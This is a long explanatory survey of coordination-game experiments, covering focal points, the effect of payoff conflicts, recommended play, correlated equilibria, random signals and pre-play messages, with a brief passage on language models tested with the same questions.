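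Christmas Day was the most popular date both among people picking freely and among those trying to match, so a player could have found it by guessing what would come to other people's minds. The two groups differed in their choice of numbers. Among people picking freely, 7 was the most popular number, chosen by 11 per cent, and fewer than 5 per cent wrote 1. Among those trying to match, 40 per cent wrote 1, almost the same proportion as in Schelling's sample. Many of them had apparently looked for a number that a rule could single out, as Schelling thought they would, rather than the one most popular among free pickers, although some may have wrongly guessed that 1 was what most people would pick.

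*Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options* (2017) compared open questions like these with short lists of options in 16 pairs of pure coordination games. In one pair, some players had to name the same car manufacturer as their partner and could write any name, while others had to choose from Honda, Mercedes, Ford, Ferrari and BMW. Players with an unrestricted choice matched more often, even though they had many more possible answers. The experimenters then asked what rules people used to find the salient option. Any one of these rules would have produced more matches with the short list if everybody had followed it, but people used different rules for short lists and open questions.

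Giving people fewer options can make it harder for them to coordinate if it removes the answer everybody would have given or makes them compare the options in new ways. For example, a person asked to name any car manufacturer may name the most familiar one. If she must choose from five well-known names, she may wonder whether Ferrari stands out for its sports cars or Honda for being the only Japanese firm.

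### Amsterdam and Nottingham

The experiments so far show that people use labels to coordinate, but most of the results fit several accounts of how they do it. In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) tested team reasoning against cognitive hierarchy theory, which for this purpose makes the same predictions as level-k reasoning. They ran one experiment in Amsterdam and another in Nottingham.

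Each experiment had 14 sets of options and about 50 participants, who did three kinds of task. They picked an option, guessed what another person had picked, or tried to coordinate with a partner who was trying to coordinate with them. If people coordinate by predicting each other's first inclinations, their answers to the third task should follow from their answers to the first two. Team reasoners' answers to the third task may differ from their answers to both of the others, because the option that people are most inclined to pick may not be the one that a good rule singles out.

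*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reuses the questions and reports how well people did on average under each instruction. It uses a normalised coordination index, which is the coordination index multiplied by the number of options. Random choice would produce a score of about 1, and a score of 2 means twice as many matches as that.

| | Picking | Guessing | Coordinating |
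|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam** | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| **Nottingham** | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

In both cities, people's tastes varied so much that picking produced hardly more matches than chance, while trying to coordinate produced about twice as many. The cities differ in the middle column. In Nottingham, people who were guessing a partner's pick agreed with one another nearly as often as people who were trying to coordinate, so guessing could explain most of the coordinators' success. In Amsterdam, it could explain very little. Bardsley and colleagues found strong support for team reasoning in the Amsterdam experiment and support for cognitive hierarchy theory in the Nottingham one.

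One of the Nottingham questions offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Ontario is the only one in Canada, so every pair would have matched if everyone had chosen the odd one out. Most people chose Florida instead, both when guessing and when coordinating. Their chance of a match was about 24 per cent when picking, 55 per cent when guessing and 58 per cent when coordinating. They seem to have asked which place the others would think of, and to have predicted one another fairly well. A team reasoner could also defend the rule "choose the most famous holiday destination", but only if she were confident that everybody ranked the five the same way.

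Aharon and colleagues used a language model to sort the answers by the kind of feature that made each option stand out. Participants in Amsterdam tended to favour options at an extreme, such as the largest or smallest, when picking or guessing, but shifted towards an option that lacked some feature all the others had when they needed to coordinate.

Bardsley and colleagues had also given participants a questionnaire, and concluded that people's reasoning depends on the context of the decision. The scores suggest that this may be because people can coordinate by following each other's inclinations when these are predictable, as they were in Nottingham, but do better to look for a rule when they aren't. The two experiments used different questions as well as different people, however, so the results don't show whether students in Amsterdam think differently from students in Nottingham or would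 have behaved the same way with the same lists.

It is also hard to infer people's reasoning from their choices. *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) points out that much of the evidence for team reasoning also fits a more ordinary explanation, in which a player chooses the best reply to a partner she expects to pick at random. In a hi-lo game, for example, such a player aims for the better match because it pays more if it succeeds. She makes the same choice as a team reasoner without considering what the two of them should do together.

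Aharon and colleagues put the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 language models, focusing on open-weight ones (models that anyone can download), and shuffled the order of the options between runs. The models often matched one another as well as people did, or better, even under the instruction to pick, where human tastes diverge. But a mixed group of models did clearly worse than people on the Nottingham questions. When the options were times of the week, people trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When the options were places, the models tended to choose the first one listed rather than Florida, which is a poor way to coordinate if the partner's list is in a different order. When told to answer as someone from Nottingham, they chose Saturday night almost every time but still did not settle on Florida. Longer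 reasoning did not help either, and one model often wrote increasingly elaborate arguments before choosing the first option.

### When the players prefer different matches

Schelling expected people's need to match to outweigh their disagreement about which match was best. He tested this with a game of heads or tails in which player 1 gets $3 and player 2 gets $2 if both name heads, while player 1 gets $2 and player 2 gets $3 if both name tails. Heads was named by 16 of the 22 people in the role of player 1 and 15 of the 22 in the role of player 2.

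He was pleased with this result, because heads was each side's best answer to what the other had done. But the conflict made coordination harder. A first player and a second player drawn at random from his sample would match 58 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent in the plain game. The second players would have averaged $1.25, the same as if everyone had tossed a coin. The seven who named tails would have averaged about $0.82, and the 15 who gave way and named heads $1.45.

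Other clues were stronger. In one puzzle, three players called A, B and C each had to write the three letters in some order. If all three wrote the same order, the player whose letter came first got $3, the second got $2 and the third got $1. Nine of 12 A's, 10 of 12 B's and 14 of 16 C's chose alphabetical order, although it gave the C's the smallest prize. Three players, one drawn from each group, would all choose it about 55 per cent of the time, whereas three people choosing at random would agree on an order only 1 time in 36. Five of the seven players who chose a different order put themselves at a disadvantage by doing so, and gained nothing.

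Schelling also posed a territorial dispute in which two commanders each had to draw a line on a map for their troops to occupy. They would avoid a clash only if the lines coincided or left practically no gap. Most people in both roles drew their line exactly along a river that crossed the map. The other 15 people drew 14 different lines, and 55 of the 56 possible pairings among them would have ended in a clash.

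Two people each had to claim a share of $100, and would get nothing if their claims totaled more than that. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. Two others claimed $49 and $49.99, perhaps to guard against a partner who claimed more than half.

The tax problem, in which two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to share a bill of $25, has the same structure, because each had to pay the full $25 if their offers added up to less than that. The problem could also be described as one in which each person has already paid $25 and they can share a $25 refund if they agree on how to divide it. Equal shares would seem natural under that description, but seven of the ten people with the lower income and five of the six with the higher income proposed splitting the bill in proportion to income. When Schelling added further details to the problem, most people in both groups proposed an equal split, even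 though the incomes were still given.

These samples were very small, and Schelling did not report paying participants. Other experimenters found only much later how fragile his conclusion could be.

### A two per cent difference

In 2008 the economists Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich published experiments in which players had to choose the same label and one label was salient. Players matched often when their payoffs were equal. The experimenters then changed the payoffs so that one player gained slightly more from matching on one label and the other player gained slightly more from matching on the other label. In the two-option games, a difference of as little as 2 per cent made players match less often than if they had chosen at random, according to *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019).

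A small difference in payoffs might weaken a focal point, but it is harder to see how it could make people coordinate less often than they would by choosing at random. Crawford and colleagues proposed a form of level-k reasoning in which labels matter only as tie-breakers. Suppose player 1 gets $5.10 if both name heads and $5 if both name tails, player 2 gets the reverse, and an unthinking player names his own better option 60 per cent of the time.

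A player 1 who expects such a partner will give way. Naming tails earns her $5 with probability 0.6, or $3 on average, and naming heads earns her $5.10 with probability 0.4, or about $2. But a player 2 who thinks in the same way also gives way, so she names tails, he names heads, and they miss. Players who think one step further expect their partner to give way and therefore insist on their own favourite, and two such players miss as well. A pair can match only if one of them gives way and the other insists. If a proportion *s* of people give way and the rest insist, the chance of a match is

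2*s*(1 − *s*)

which is never more than one half, and is 42 per cent if *s* is 0.7. With equal payoffs, by contrast, the unthinking player has nothing to go on except the label, and everyone who thinks further follows it.

By trying to outguess each other over ten cents, the players risk losing five dollars. If both ignored the difference and used the label, they would get $5 or $5.10 every time. Jonas van Elten and Stefan Penczynski later studied directly how people reason in these games. Isoni and colleagues report that they found level-k reasoning more common when the players' interests conflicted and team reasoning more common when they did not. Conflicting interests therefore seem to change how players think about the choice, as well as what they choose.

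The tie-breaker theory goes too far, though, if it implies that players always ignore a clue once their interests differ. In *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) used games with three possible matches, two of which were mirror images. The third was unique, which made it the best target for a team. No label stood out, so players had to identify it from its payoffs.

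In two of these games the payoffs for matching were as follows, with player 1's payoff first:

| | First match | Second match | Third match | Players who chose the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Game A** | 10, 9 | 9, 10 | 9, 9 | 69% |
| **Game B** | 10, 9 | 9, 10 | 9, 8 | 5.6% |

Level-k reasoning leads nobody to the third match in either game. A player who expects her partner to choose at random does best to aim for the match that gives her 10. A player who expects her partner to aim for his own 10 does best to accept 9, and further steps of reasoning alternate between these two matches. Most players in game A nevertheless chose the third.

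When one player's payoff from the third match in a coordination game fell from 9 to 8, almost everyone abandoned it. It was still the sensible target for a team, because two players who both chose it would be sure of 9 and 8, while two who guessed between the first two matches would expect 4.75 each. Faillo and colleagues found that people are more likely to look for what is best collectively if it also gives the players more equal payoffs than the alternatives do, and less likely if the other matches would be better for everyone. Perhaps players find it hard to aim deliberately for the worst match, even when it is the only one they can both pick out.

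### Dividing discs on a bargaining table

Crawford's games required both players to choose the same thing, but in many real disputes two people must claim different things to avoid a fight over property. They may then coordinate by using a relation between a person and an object, such as whose house a parking space is in front of.

Isoni, Sugden and colleagues built games of this kind in 2013, and the 2019 experiment adapts them. Two players see the same nine-by-nine grid on separate screens. The grid has a base square for each player and two discs. Each player privately claims one disc, both or neither. If both players claim the same disc, they both get nothing. Otherwise, they keep what they claimed. Claiming neither disc never earns anything, and claiming both earns something only if the other player claims neither. Sensible players therefore claim one disc each, and succeed if they choose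 different ones.

In the main version, one disc lies near each base, which suggests that each player should take the nearer one. In the comparison version, both discs are equally far from both bases. Players can still tell left from right, but that distinction has helped people coordinate much less than distance has.

The disc values determine whether the players disagree. If both discs are worth the same amount to both players, the game is one of pure coordination. If one disc is worth £11 to each player and the other is worth £10, both want the £11 disc, and any agreement leaves one of them with the £10 disc.

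In the 2013 experiments, players coordinated significantly more often with clues of this kind than without them, even when their interests conflicted. But conflict made them less likely to succeed with any given clue, contrary to Schelling's expectation that players would discipline themselves to accept the smaller share. In earlier experiments, players with conflicting interests had also coordinated using other clues, such as their partner's gender or which player the instructions described as moving first, although neither could see the other's move before choosing.

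People may manage better here than with matching labels for several reasons. "I take the one near me, and you take the one near you" sounds like a fair division, while "we both choose heads" sounds like one player's victory. The freedom to claim both discs or neither also makes the game feel more like bargaining. When Isoni and colleagues forced players in the earlier study to claim exactly one disc, closeness became a somewhat less effective clue, even though the rule removed only options that a sensible player would not have used.

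The 2019 experiment tested whether players would do better if the conflict were less obvious. People outside the laboratory seldom know to within 2 per cent what an agreement is worth to somebody else. Showing both players' payoffs on the screen may therefore draw attention to a conflict they would otherwise hardly have noticed.

Isoni and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, both players knew all the values. In the second, each knew only what the discs were worth to herself. In the third, neither knew which disc was worth more to anyone. The positions of the discs and how much each player knew were always common knowledge. The experimenters expected players who knew only their own values to do better than players in open conflict, and players who knew no exact values to do as well as players with nothing to disagree about.

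Neither prediction held. A player who knows only that the far disc is worth £11 to her and the near one £10 can't tell which disc her partner prefers, so she would do well to ignore the difference and take the near one. Players found this hard, and those who knew only their own values coordinated, if anything, less often than those who could see that their interests conflicted. Without exact values to distract them, players made better use of closeness, but still less than in pure coordination games.

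People can learn to coordinate without exact payoff information. Isoni and colleagues cite an experiment by Marina Agranov and Andrew Schotter in which players had only coarse information about payoffs. They played repeatedly with different strangers, saw the results of each round, and learned to coordinate on the salient label. The bargaining-table players had no such chance to learn, so their failures may be more typical of first encounters than of the disputes that people in a town or a trade settle every week.

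In all these games, a player who gives way loses a pound or a few cents, while one who fails to coordinate loses several times as much. Schelling's argument depends on that ratio, and the experiments test it under favourable conditions, not where giving way would mean losing a job or territory. Melanie Parravano and Anders Poulsen varied the stakes in 2015 and found that larger stakes increased coordination on the salient label when payoffs were equal, but not when they were unequal. Even their larger stakes were sums a university could afford to pay students.

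Students at one university are unusually likely to agree about what stands out, because they are of similar ages, usually share a language, and have taken many of the same exams and watched many of the same television programmes. The experimenter also shows both players the same options and tells them so. Failure to match under these conditions is strong evidence that the clue was weak or that the players resisted it, but success may not carry over to people with less in common. For example, two drivers approaching a narrow bridge from opposite sides may each see an obvious reason to go first, without knowing whether the other can see it too.

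## Experiments in which a strategy is recommended to the players

A recommendation may help when players have only one clue and it is weak or they resist it. Schelling's two small tests were encouraging. Everyone accepted the mediator's split of the lost $16, and all but one of the people whose partner had proposed the letter R went along with it. Only five of the eight proposers in Schelling's sample stuck to their own proposal. A proposer and a partner drawn at random would both have written R 56 per cent of the time, whereas two people choosing at random among five letters would match 20 per cent of the time. The three proposers who dropped R, their own favourite, may have expected their partners to refuse it.

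Schelling did not compare these groups with people who had received no message. Later experimenters did. They also used real money and recommended options that the players would not otherwise have chosen.

### Recommending a worse option

People who follow a recommendation to choose the best option might have chosen it anyway. Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio (1992), in *Credible assignments in coordination games*, tested whether players would follow a recommendation to choose a worse one. An arbiter assigned a strategy to each player in a two-person coordination game, and the assignment was common knowledge but not binding. In one game, the players could match in three ways, one of which was better for both players than the other two. When the arbiter assigned one of the worse matches, 48 per cent of the players followed the assignment.

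Players also resisted assignments that conflicted with symmetry, the principle that people in identical positions should be treated alike. All these assignments were equilibria, but Van Huyck and colleagues found that this was not enough to make players comply when an assignment conflicted with payoff dominance or symmetry.

In *How effective is advice from interested parties?*, Kuang, Weber and Dana (2007) repeated the test with a game in which two players each choose *a*, *b* or *c*. Each player gets 6 points if both choose *a*, 5 if both choose *b*, 4 if both choose *c*, and nothing if their choices differ. Without advice, all 20 players chose *a*. When the experimenter advised another 18 players to choose *b*, nine did and the other nine chose *a*.

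That is nearly the worst possible result for the players. Two people drawn at random from the second group would match only 47 per cent of the time and average about 2.6 points each. They would have had 6 each if everyone had ignored the advice and 5 each if everyone had followed it. A player does better with *b* only if she thinks her partner will choose it with probability above 6/11, or about 55 per cent. With compliance near one half, neither the players who followed the advice nor those who ignored it were making an obvious mistake. The advice drew enough players away from the existing focal point to disrupt coordination, but too few to make *b* the new one.

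In *Equilibrium selection in experimental games with recommended play*, Brandts and Macleod (1995) found that 31 per cent of players in a different game followed a recommendation to play the worse equilibrium. They also recommended imperfect equilibria, which would not survive even a tiny chance of a mistake. For example, suppose two players get 1 each if both choose *a* and nothing otherwise. It is an equilibrium for both to choose *b*, because neither can gain by switching alone, but it is imperfect because *b* never does better than *a* and does worse if the partner chooses *a*. Subjects did not follow recommendations to play imperfect equilibria, and instead chose strategies that made sense even if their partner might make a mistake.

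Recommendations work better in the stag hunt, where everybody prefers the better equilibrium but aiming for it is risky. In *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game*, most subjects failed to reach the better equilibrium when nobody assigned it, but most reached it every time when somebody did. The assignment gave players a reason to think that their partner would take the same risk.

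Recommending an efficient plan does not always get players to follow it. A public goods game resembles a prisoner's dilemma for a group. Each member can pay into a common fund that benefits everybody, but gains in the short run by keeping her money and letting the others pay. *Credible assignments can improve efficiency in laboratory public goods games (2005)* defines a credible assignment as one that the participants follow. The experimenters found it difficult to make the equal and fully efficient assignment credible in groups of four, even though the groups played repeatedly and everyone received the same message.

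### Asking one player to give way

In the game of Chicken, each of two players either yields or insists, and each does best by insisting while the other yields. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, gave each player 7 points if both yielded and nothing if both insisted. If only one yielded, that player got 3 points and the other got 9. Without a recommendation, players came close to the mixed equilibrium, in which each insists two times in five and earns 5.4 points on average.

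The experimenters then used a computer as a mediator. It drew a combination of strategies at random, using probabilities that they had announced to everyone, and privately showed each player her own part. A total of 192 subjects played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, against changing partners. Each group faced one of four plans:

- **Taking turns:** one player insists and the other yields, with equal chances for each.
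- **Good:** the two unequal outcomes and "both yield" are equally likely.
- **Bad:** each unequal outcome has a 40 per cent chance, and the computer tells both players to insist the other 20 per cent of the time.
- **Very good:** the computer tells both players to yield 80 per cent of the time, and each unequal outcome has a 10 per cent chance.

The first three plans are correlated equilibria, so obeying is the best reply to a partner who obeys. The very good plan is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to yield by the computer can be fairly sure that her partner was told the same. If her partner obeys, she can expect 8 points from insisting and only about 6.6 from yielding.

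| Plan | Average points if both always obey | Correlated equilibrium? | Recommendations followed | Expected from players who ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Taking turns** | 6.0 | Yes | 67% | 50% |
| **Good** | 6.3 | Yes | 73% | 53% |
| **Bad** | 4.8 | Yes | 54% | 48% |
| **Very good** | 6.8 | No | 60% | 58% |

The last column matters because a player who ignores the computer will still do what it recommends about half the time. Compared with that figure, recommendations clearly influenced players under the taking-turns and good plans but had little effect under the other two. By the last five rounds, compliance had risen to 76 per cent under the good plan and fallen to 51 per cent under the very good one. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people typically follow recommendations only if these form a correlated equilibrium that pays more than the players could otherwise expect.

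The bad plan shows how doubts about others can undermine advice that would otherwise be worth following. A player told to yield knew that the computer had told her partner to insist. If he obeyed, she would get 3 points by yielding and nothing by insisting, as under the taking-turns plan. But partners told to insist under the bad plan did so only 48 per cent of the time. Against such a partner, yielding earns an average of about 5.1 points and insisting about 4.7, so she gains little by following the recommendation. Duffy and Feltovich also found that subjects were more likely to follow recommendations when doing so had worked well for them in earlier rounds, though past success explained only a small part of their behaviour.

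Some players did not follow the recommendation even when it favoured them. Under the taking-turns plan, people obeyed instructions to yield 78 per cent of the time but instructions to insist only 57 per cent. Given how often their partners yielded, insisting would have earned them about 7 points, while yielding earned about 6.1. Those who yielded instead seem to have worried that their partners would not give way, which happened 22 per cent of the time, and perhaps some disliked taking the larger share. The gain in average payoffs under the two successful plans was too small to be statistically significant.

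Cason and Sharma (2006), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, tested whether distrust or feelings about the partner's earnings caused such refusals. In their version of Chicken, both players got 39 points if both yielded and 3 if both insisted. If only one yielded, that player got 9 and the other got 48. The recommended plan put a 37.5 per cent chance on each unequal outcome and 25 per cent on both yielding. If both players followed it, they would average about 31 points each, compared with about 20 in the mixed equilibrium. Subjects followed roughly 80 per cent of the recommendations but were reluctant to follow certain ones.

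Players had little reason to follow some of the recommendations. A player told to yield expects 21 points whether she yields or insists, even if she is certain that her partner will obey. Any suspicion that he might yield when told to insist therefore gives her a reason to insist.

Cason and Sharma then had subjects play against robots that always followed the recommendations, and the subjects now followed them too. They still did so when another human received the robot's earnings. If envy or a sense of fairness had caused the earlier refusals, subjects should have refused again in this version. They had apparently refused earlier because they were unsure what other people would do.

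Public recommendations can also settle conflicts of this kind, and legal scholars have used them as a small model of law. People usually explain obedience to law by fear of punishment or respect for the law's authority. In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (2005), Richard McAdams and Janice Nadler tested a third possibility, that law works partly by making one outcome focal. For example, two drivers who meet at a junction both want to go first, but each would rather give way than crash, so a yield sign facing one of them may work even when no police are present.

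In one experiment, subjects played a game like Chicken after hearing a message that singled out one of the two unequal equilibria and carried no reward or penalty. The message made that outcome more likely, whether it came from another subject acting as leader or from a mechanical spinner that players could see was random. The leader had a significantly stronger effect than the spinner only when the experimenters had chosen the leader on merit. Players have no obligation to obey a spinner, so its influence is good evidence for the focal point theory. The extra influence of a leader chosen on merit suggests that legitimacy also matters, though perhaps only because each player expects the other to take such a leader more seriously.

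### Random numbers as focal points

Economists have also studied signals that, unlike a spinner, don't point to a strategy for each player. They call these signals sunspots, after William Jevons's nineteenth-century theory that activity on the sun was related to the business cycle. The word now covers any random event that doesn't affect payoffs but may still influence choices because people expect it to influence others.

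In *The Power of Sunspots*, Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017) had pairs of players each choose a number from 0 to 100. Players earned the most if their numbers matched, and otherwise lost an amount proportional to the square of the distance between their numbers. Any number paid equally well if both players chose it. Without a signal, 50 is the natural choice because it is the best guess for a player who thinks high and low numbers equally likely, and it is never more than 50 away from the partner's choice.

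Both players then saw a random number, either 0 or 100. Both numbers were as far as possible from the safe choice, and the experimenters did not train anyone to use the signal. Groups that received only this public signal still reliably came to choose the number they saw. They took the signal at face value, as Farrell and Rabin would expect, although choosing the opposite number would have worked equally well.

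In other groups, each player saw a private signal that usually but not always agreed with the partner's. Following such a signal is not an equilibrium. Suppose the two signals agree 90 per cent of the time and my partner always chooses the number he sees. If I see 100, he will choose 100 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so my best choice is the average, 90. If he reasons the same way, he also moves towards the middle, and my best choice falls to 82. Further adjustments lead us both to 50. Yet some groups with highly correlated private signals kept following them. Players lose little by doing so when the signals nearly always agree, and they may not notice that a slightly more moderate number would earn more.

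Private signals also weakened the influence of public ones. When players received both, some groups chose numbers closer to 50 than the public signal suggested, some ignored all the signals, and some never managed to coordinate. Fehr and colleagues found that a signal's influence grew steadily with the probability that both players had received the same one.

People do not follow a random signal in every game. In an earlier experiment by John Duffy and Eric Fisher, subjects followed random messages only if the wording had a clear meaning in the game. Julie Beugnot and colleagues found no sign that people coordinated on a random signal when they could choose another equilibrium that paid more and was safer. Players seem to ignore an irrelevant signal for the same reasons they resisted a poor recommendation.

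### Obeying the experimenter

Laboratory subjects may follow a recommendation because they want to please the experimenter. If so, the results would be better evidence of that desire than of how people coordinate.

Duffy and Feltovich designed the very good plan in Chicken to check whether subjects were trying to please the experimenters or taking any advice that promised high earnings. Such subjects should have followed this plan more than any other, but subjects came to follow it only about half the time. The experimenters had also told them that the recommendations were optional, and a quiz before the game included the statement "You are required to follow the recommendations", for which the correct answer was "false". Duffy and Feltovich still allow that the word "recommendations" may have encouraged some obedience.

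Other results also suggest that players do not simply obey recommendations. When the experimenter advised players to choose *b*, half chose *a*, and players ignored recommendations to play imperfect equilibria. In the number game, players used a random signal that nobody had advised them to follow.

A subtler worry, and one that is harder to dismiss, is that a player with no wish to please the experimenter may still have good reason to obey him because she expects others to. The recommendation then works exactly as it should under the theory of focal points, but its influence depends on the authority of a professor in a laboratory, and a recommender with less authority might have less influence.

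Kuang and colleagues examined this by changing who gave the advice. They added a third player, who made no choice but received 5 points if the other two both chose *b* and nothing otherwise. The first two players' payoffs stayed the same. With the third player present, 61 per cent of the players chose *b* without any advice, where nobody had before. These players were apparently willing to give up a point to be fair to the third player, or expected their partners to be.

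In one version the third player gave the advice, and every third player naturally recommended *b*. In another, the advice came from a student who had read the rules and made a recommendation a few days earlier. The student was paid a fixed sum and gained nothing if the players followed the advice.

| | Players who chose *b* | Pairs in which both did |
|---|---|---|
| **No advice** | 11 of 18 | 3 of 9 |
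| **Advice from the third player** | 20 of 32 | 5 of 16 |
| **Advice from a neutral student** | 26 of 32 | 12 of 16 |

When a fellow student with no special authority recommended *b*, the proportion of pairs that coordinated on it more than doubled. The same recommendation from the third player had almost no effect. The groups were small, and the difference in individual choices was only just statistically significant, but the difference in how often pairs coordinated was clearer. When a neutral student recommended *a* instead, 95 per cent of the players followed the recommendation.

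As with the café owner's sign, an adviser's motive should matter only if it makes the players doubt each other. When the third player recommended *b*, 20 of 32 players chose it, which made *b* the better choice. But a player who resents a self-interested recommendation may suppose that her partner resents it too, which is enough to make the recommendation ineffective.

The third player's advice also had more effect on people who had already played a round without advice, 83 per cent of whom chose *b* when they received it. Interested advice may therefore fail only when people are new to the game. Kuang and colleagues had not expected this effect and did not try to explain it.

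### Messages from the players themselves

The players themselves have the most at stake in a recommendation. Aumann's objection to believing their promises does not apply when the safe strategy always pays the same. Charness reports that Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross used a game of this kind in a 1992 experiment. Each player chose between a safe strategy worth 800 and a risky one worth 1,000 if the partner also chose it and nothing otherwise. To justify the risk, a player needed to be 80 per cent confident that her partner would also take it.

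Without messages, no pairs reached the better equilibrium. When one player could announce an intention, 53 per cent did, and when both could, 90 per cent did. The two messages seldom conflicted, because all the players wanted the same equilibrium and lacked only confidence that the other would aim for it. When only one player makes an announcement, the listener learns what the speaker intends, but the speaker has to guess how the listener has taken it. When both announce the risky strategy, each has heard the other's intention.

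Clark and colleagues repeated this game in Manchester with messages from both players, and compared it with a second game, to which Aumann's objection does apply. In the second game, the risky strategy paid the same as before, but the safe one paid 900 if the partner took the risk and 700 if the partner didn't. A player who intended to play safe could therefore gain 200 by persuading her partner to take the risk. In each session, 20 people played ten rounds, each time with a different partner.

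Charness ran his own test in Barcelona, in which only one player sent messages. He used three stag hunts to which the objection applies. Each player got 90 if both took the risk and 70 if both played safe. If only one played safe, that player got 80 and the other got 50, 10 or nothing, depending on the version.

| Experiment | Who sent messages | Does Aumann's objection apply? | Better equilibrium without messages | With messages |
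|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Russell Cooper and others** | One player | No | 0% | 53% |
| **Russell Cooper and others** | Both players | No | 0% | 90% |
| **Clark and colleagues** | Both players | No | 2% | 70% |
| **Clark and colleagues** | Both players | Yes | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| **Charness** | One player | Yes | 19% | 86% |

The Manchester results support Aumann. People made much the same announcements in both games, and by the fourth round 88 per cent of announcements were of the risky strategy. When both players had announced it, they chose it more than 96 per cent of the time in the game where nobody had a reason to mislead, but less than half the time in the other game. In that second game, messages raised mismatches from 27 to 47 per cent of outcomes, because some people trusted a promise that their partner did not keep. Players also needed more confidence in their partner to choose the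 risky strategy in the second game, 87.5 per cent instead of 80, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because without messages people behaved almost identically in the two games.

In Barcelona, by contrast, senders announced the risky strategy 95 per cent of the time, and when they did, both they and their listeners chose it 94 per cent of the time. Charness found nearly the same success in all three versions, although the confidence a player needed rose from two-thirds to seven-eighths.

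Neither Aumann's argument nor the amount of risk can account for the difference between the two cities, since the riskiest Barcelona game required the same confidence in one's partner as the Manchester game. In Barcelona only one player made a promise, marking it by hand on a slip of paper, while in Manchester both players typed theirs simultaneously. But the 1992 experiment found that messages from both players worked better than messages from one, so one-way messages alone do not explain why Charness got the stronger result in Barcelona. The Barcelona students also chose the risky strategy more often without messages, 35 per cent of the time compared with 19 per cent in Manchester. A promise may be easier to believe among people who already half expect their partner to choose that strategy.

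To test whether players treated the written slips as contracts, Charness used them in a prisoner's dilemma. Senders promised to cooperate 80 per cent of the time, but both senders and receivers defected 90 per cent of the time. Players did not keep written promises as a matter of honour, at least when breaking them earned more regardless of what the other player did.

He also tested Farrell's suggestion that the order of speaking and choosing matters, by having senders record their choice before writing their message. Listeners knew this. When the message announced the risky strategy, both players chose it only 46 per cent of the time, and the overall results were not statistically distinguishable from those without messages. Some groups coordinated well and others hardly at all. The messages were nearly the same as before, but listeners had reason to wonder what the sender had already chosen.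 Aumann's objection therefore seems to describe how people think when the chance to mislead is obvious, and to matter much less when the sender has yet to choose.

*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* uses three two-player games to compare messages with information about a partner's past actions. Both made successful coordination more likely and raised payoffs.

### How a recommender gains or loses credibility

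An adviser who makes many recommendations builds up a track record. In *Fool Me Once*, David Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) studied groups of five investors and one adviser who stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, every investor either kept 7 points or invested them. Investing paid one point for each person who invested, plus the quality of the project, a random number from 0 to 5. If the quality was 3, for example, those who invested would get 8 points each if all five did so, 7 if four did, which was the same as not investing, and 6 if three did.

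The investors did not know the project's quality. The adviser had an imperfect estimate of it and could send one of two messages, "Invest" or "Don't Invest". She earned 10 points if everyone invested in a project with a quality of at least 1 or nobody invested in a worthless one, and 2 points otherwise. So when the quality was 1 or 2, she wanted everyone to invest even though the investors could not gain.

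An adviser in this position needs people to believe both that the project is good and that others will follow her advice. David Cooper and colleagues call the second of these social credibility. A failed recommendation is evidence about the other followers as well as the adviser. Investors were less likely to follow a recommendation after an earlier one had turned out badly, even when the project had been sound and had failed only because too few people invested.

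Most advisers seem to have understood this. They usually avoided recommending investments that were certain to hurt the investors, and often avoided recommending those that could succeed only if nearly everybody took part. Investors were more willing to follow advisers who said "Invest" less often.

The experimenters compared these advisers with a computer that recommended investment whenever that suited an adviser's immediate interest. Investors did worse under the computer, and it earned no more than the human advisers because its poor advice made investors trust it less. Investors failed to make the same choice in 41 per cent of rounds with the computer, compared with 22 to 34 per cent in the other versions. More accurate information helped advisers more than any other change the experimenters tried, partly because it prevented honest mistakes that would have looked like bad advice.

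In one version, the investors received the same estimate of quality as the adviser, so she could tell them nothing new about the project and her message could only help them predict one another. They still responded strongly to it. This is the clearest evidence in the experiment that a recommendation can work by coordinating people as well as by informing them.

How an adviser is appointed can also affect her influence. David Cooper and colleagues cite an experiment in which elected leaders coordinated a group better than leaders picked at random, which fits McAdams and Nadler's result for leaders chosen on merit. Cooper and colleagues also cite work by Rick Wilson and Carl Rhodes, who found that a leader's suggestion improved coordination but had less effect as it became more likely that the leader could gain by deceiving the group.

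At the end of their experiment, David Cooper and colleagues moved the advisers to new groups and showed the new investors each adviser's history. The investors were less likely to follow an adviser who had given more bad advice to her previous group, even though they had never lost anything by listening to her themselves.

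## Experiments that vary who knows about the announcement

In most experiments with recommendations, the players knew that everybody else had received the same recommendation, so they may have been responding to the advice itself or to the knowledge that the others had it too. To separate these effects, other experimenters kept the message as constant as they could and varied who knew about it. They used games in which relying on other people is risky, because publicity should matter most there.

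### The minimum-effort game

Most of these experiments use the minimum-effort game, also called the weak-link game, which extends the stag hunt to more players and more choices. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, in *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, compare it to preparing an aircraft for departure. Pilots, cleaners, baggage handlers and the people loading fuel and food must all finish before the plane can leave, so the slowest group sets the departure time and the other groups gain nothing by finishing sooner.

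In the usual version, each player privately chooses a whole number from 1 to 7, which represents effort. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, use this payoff in dollars:

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number)

| Own number | Lowest in the group is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
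| **4** | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| **1** | – | – | $0.70 |

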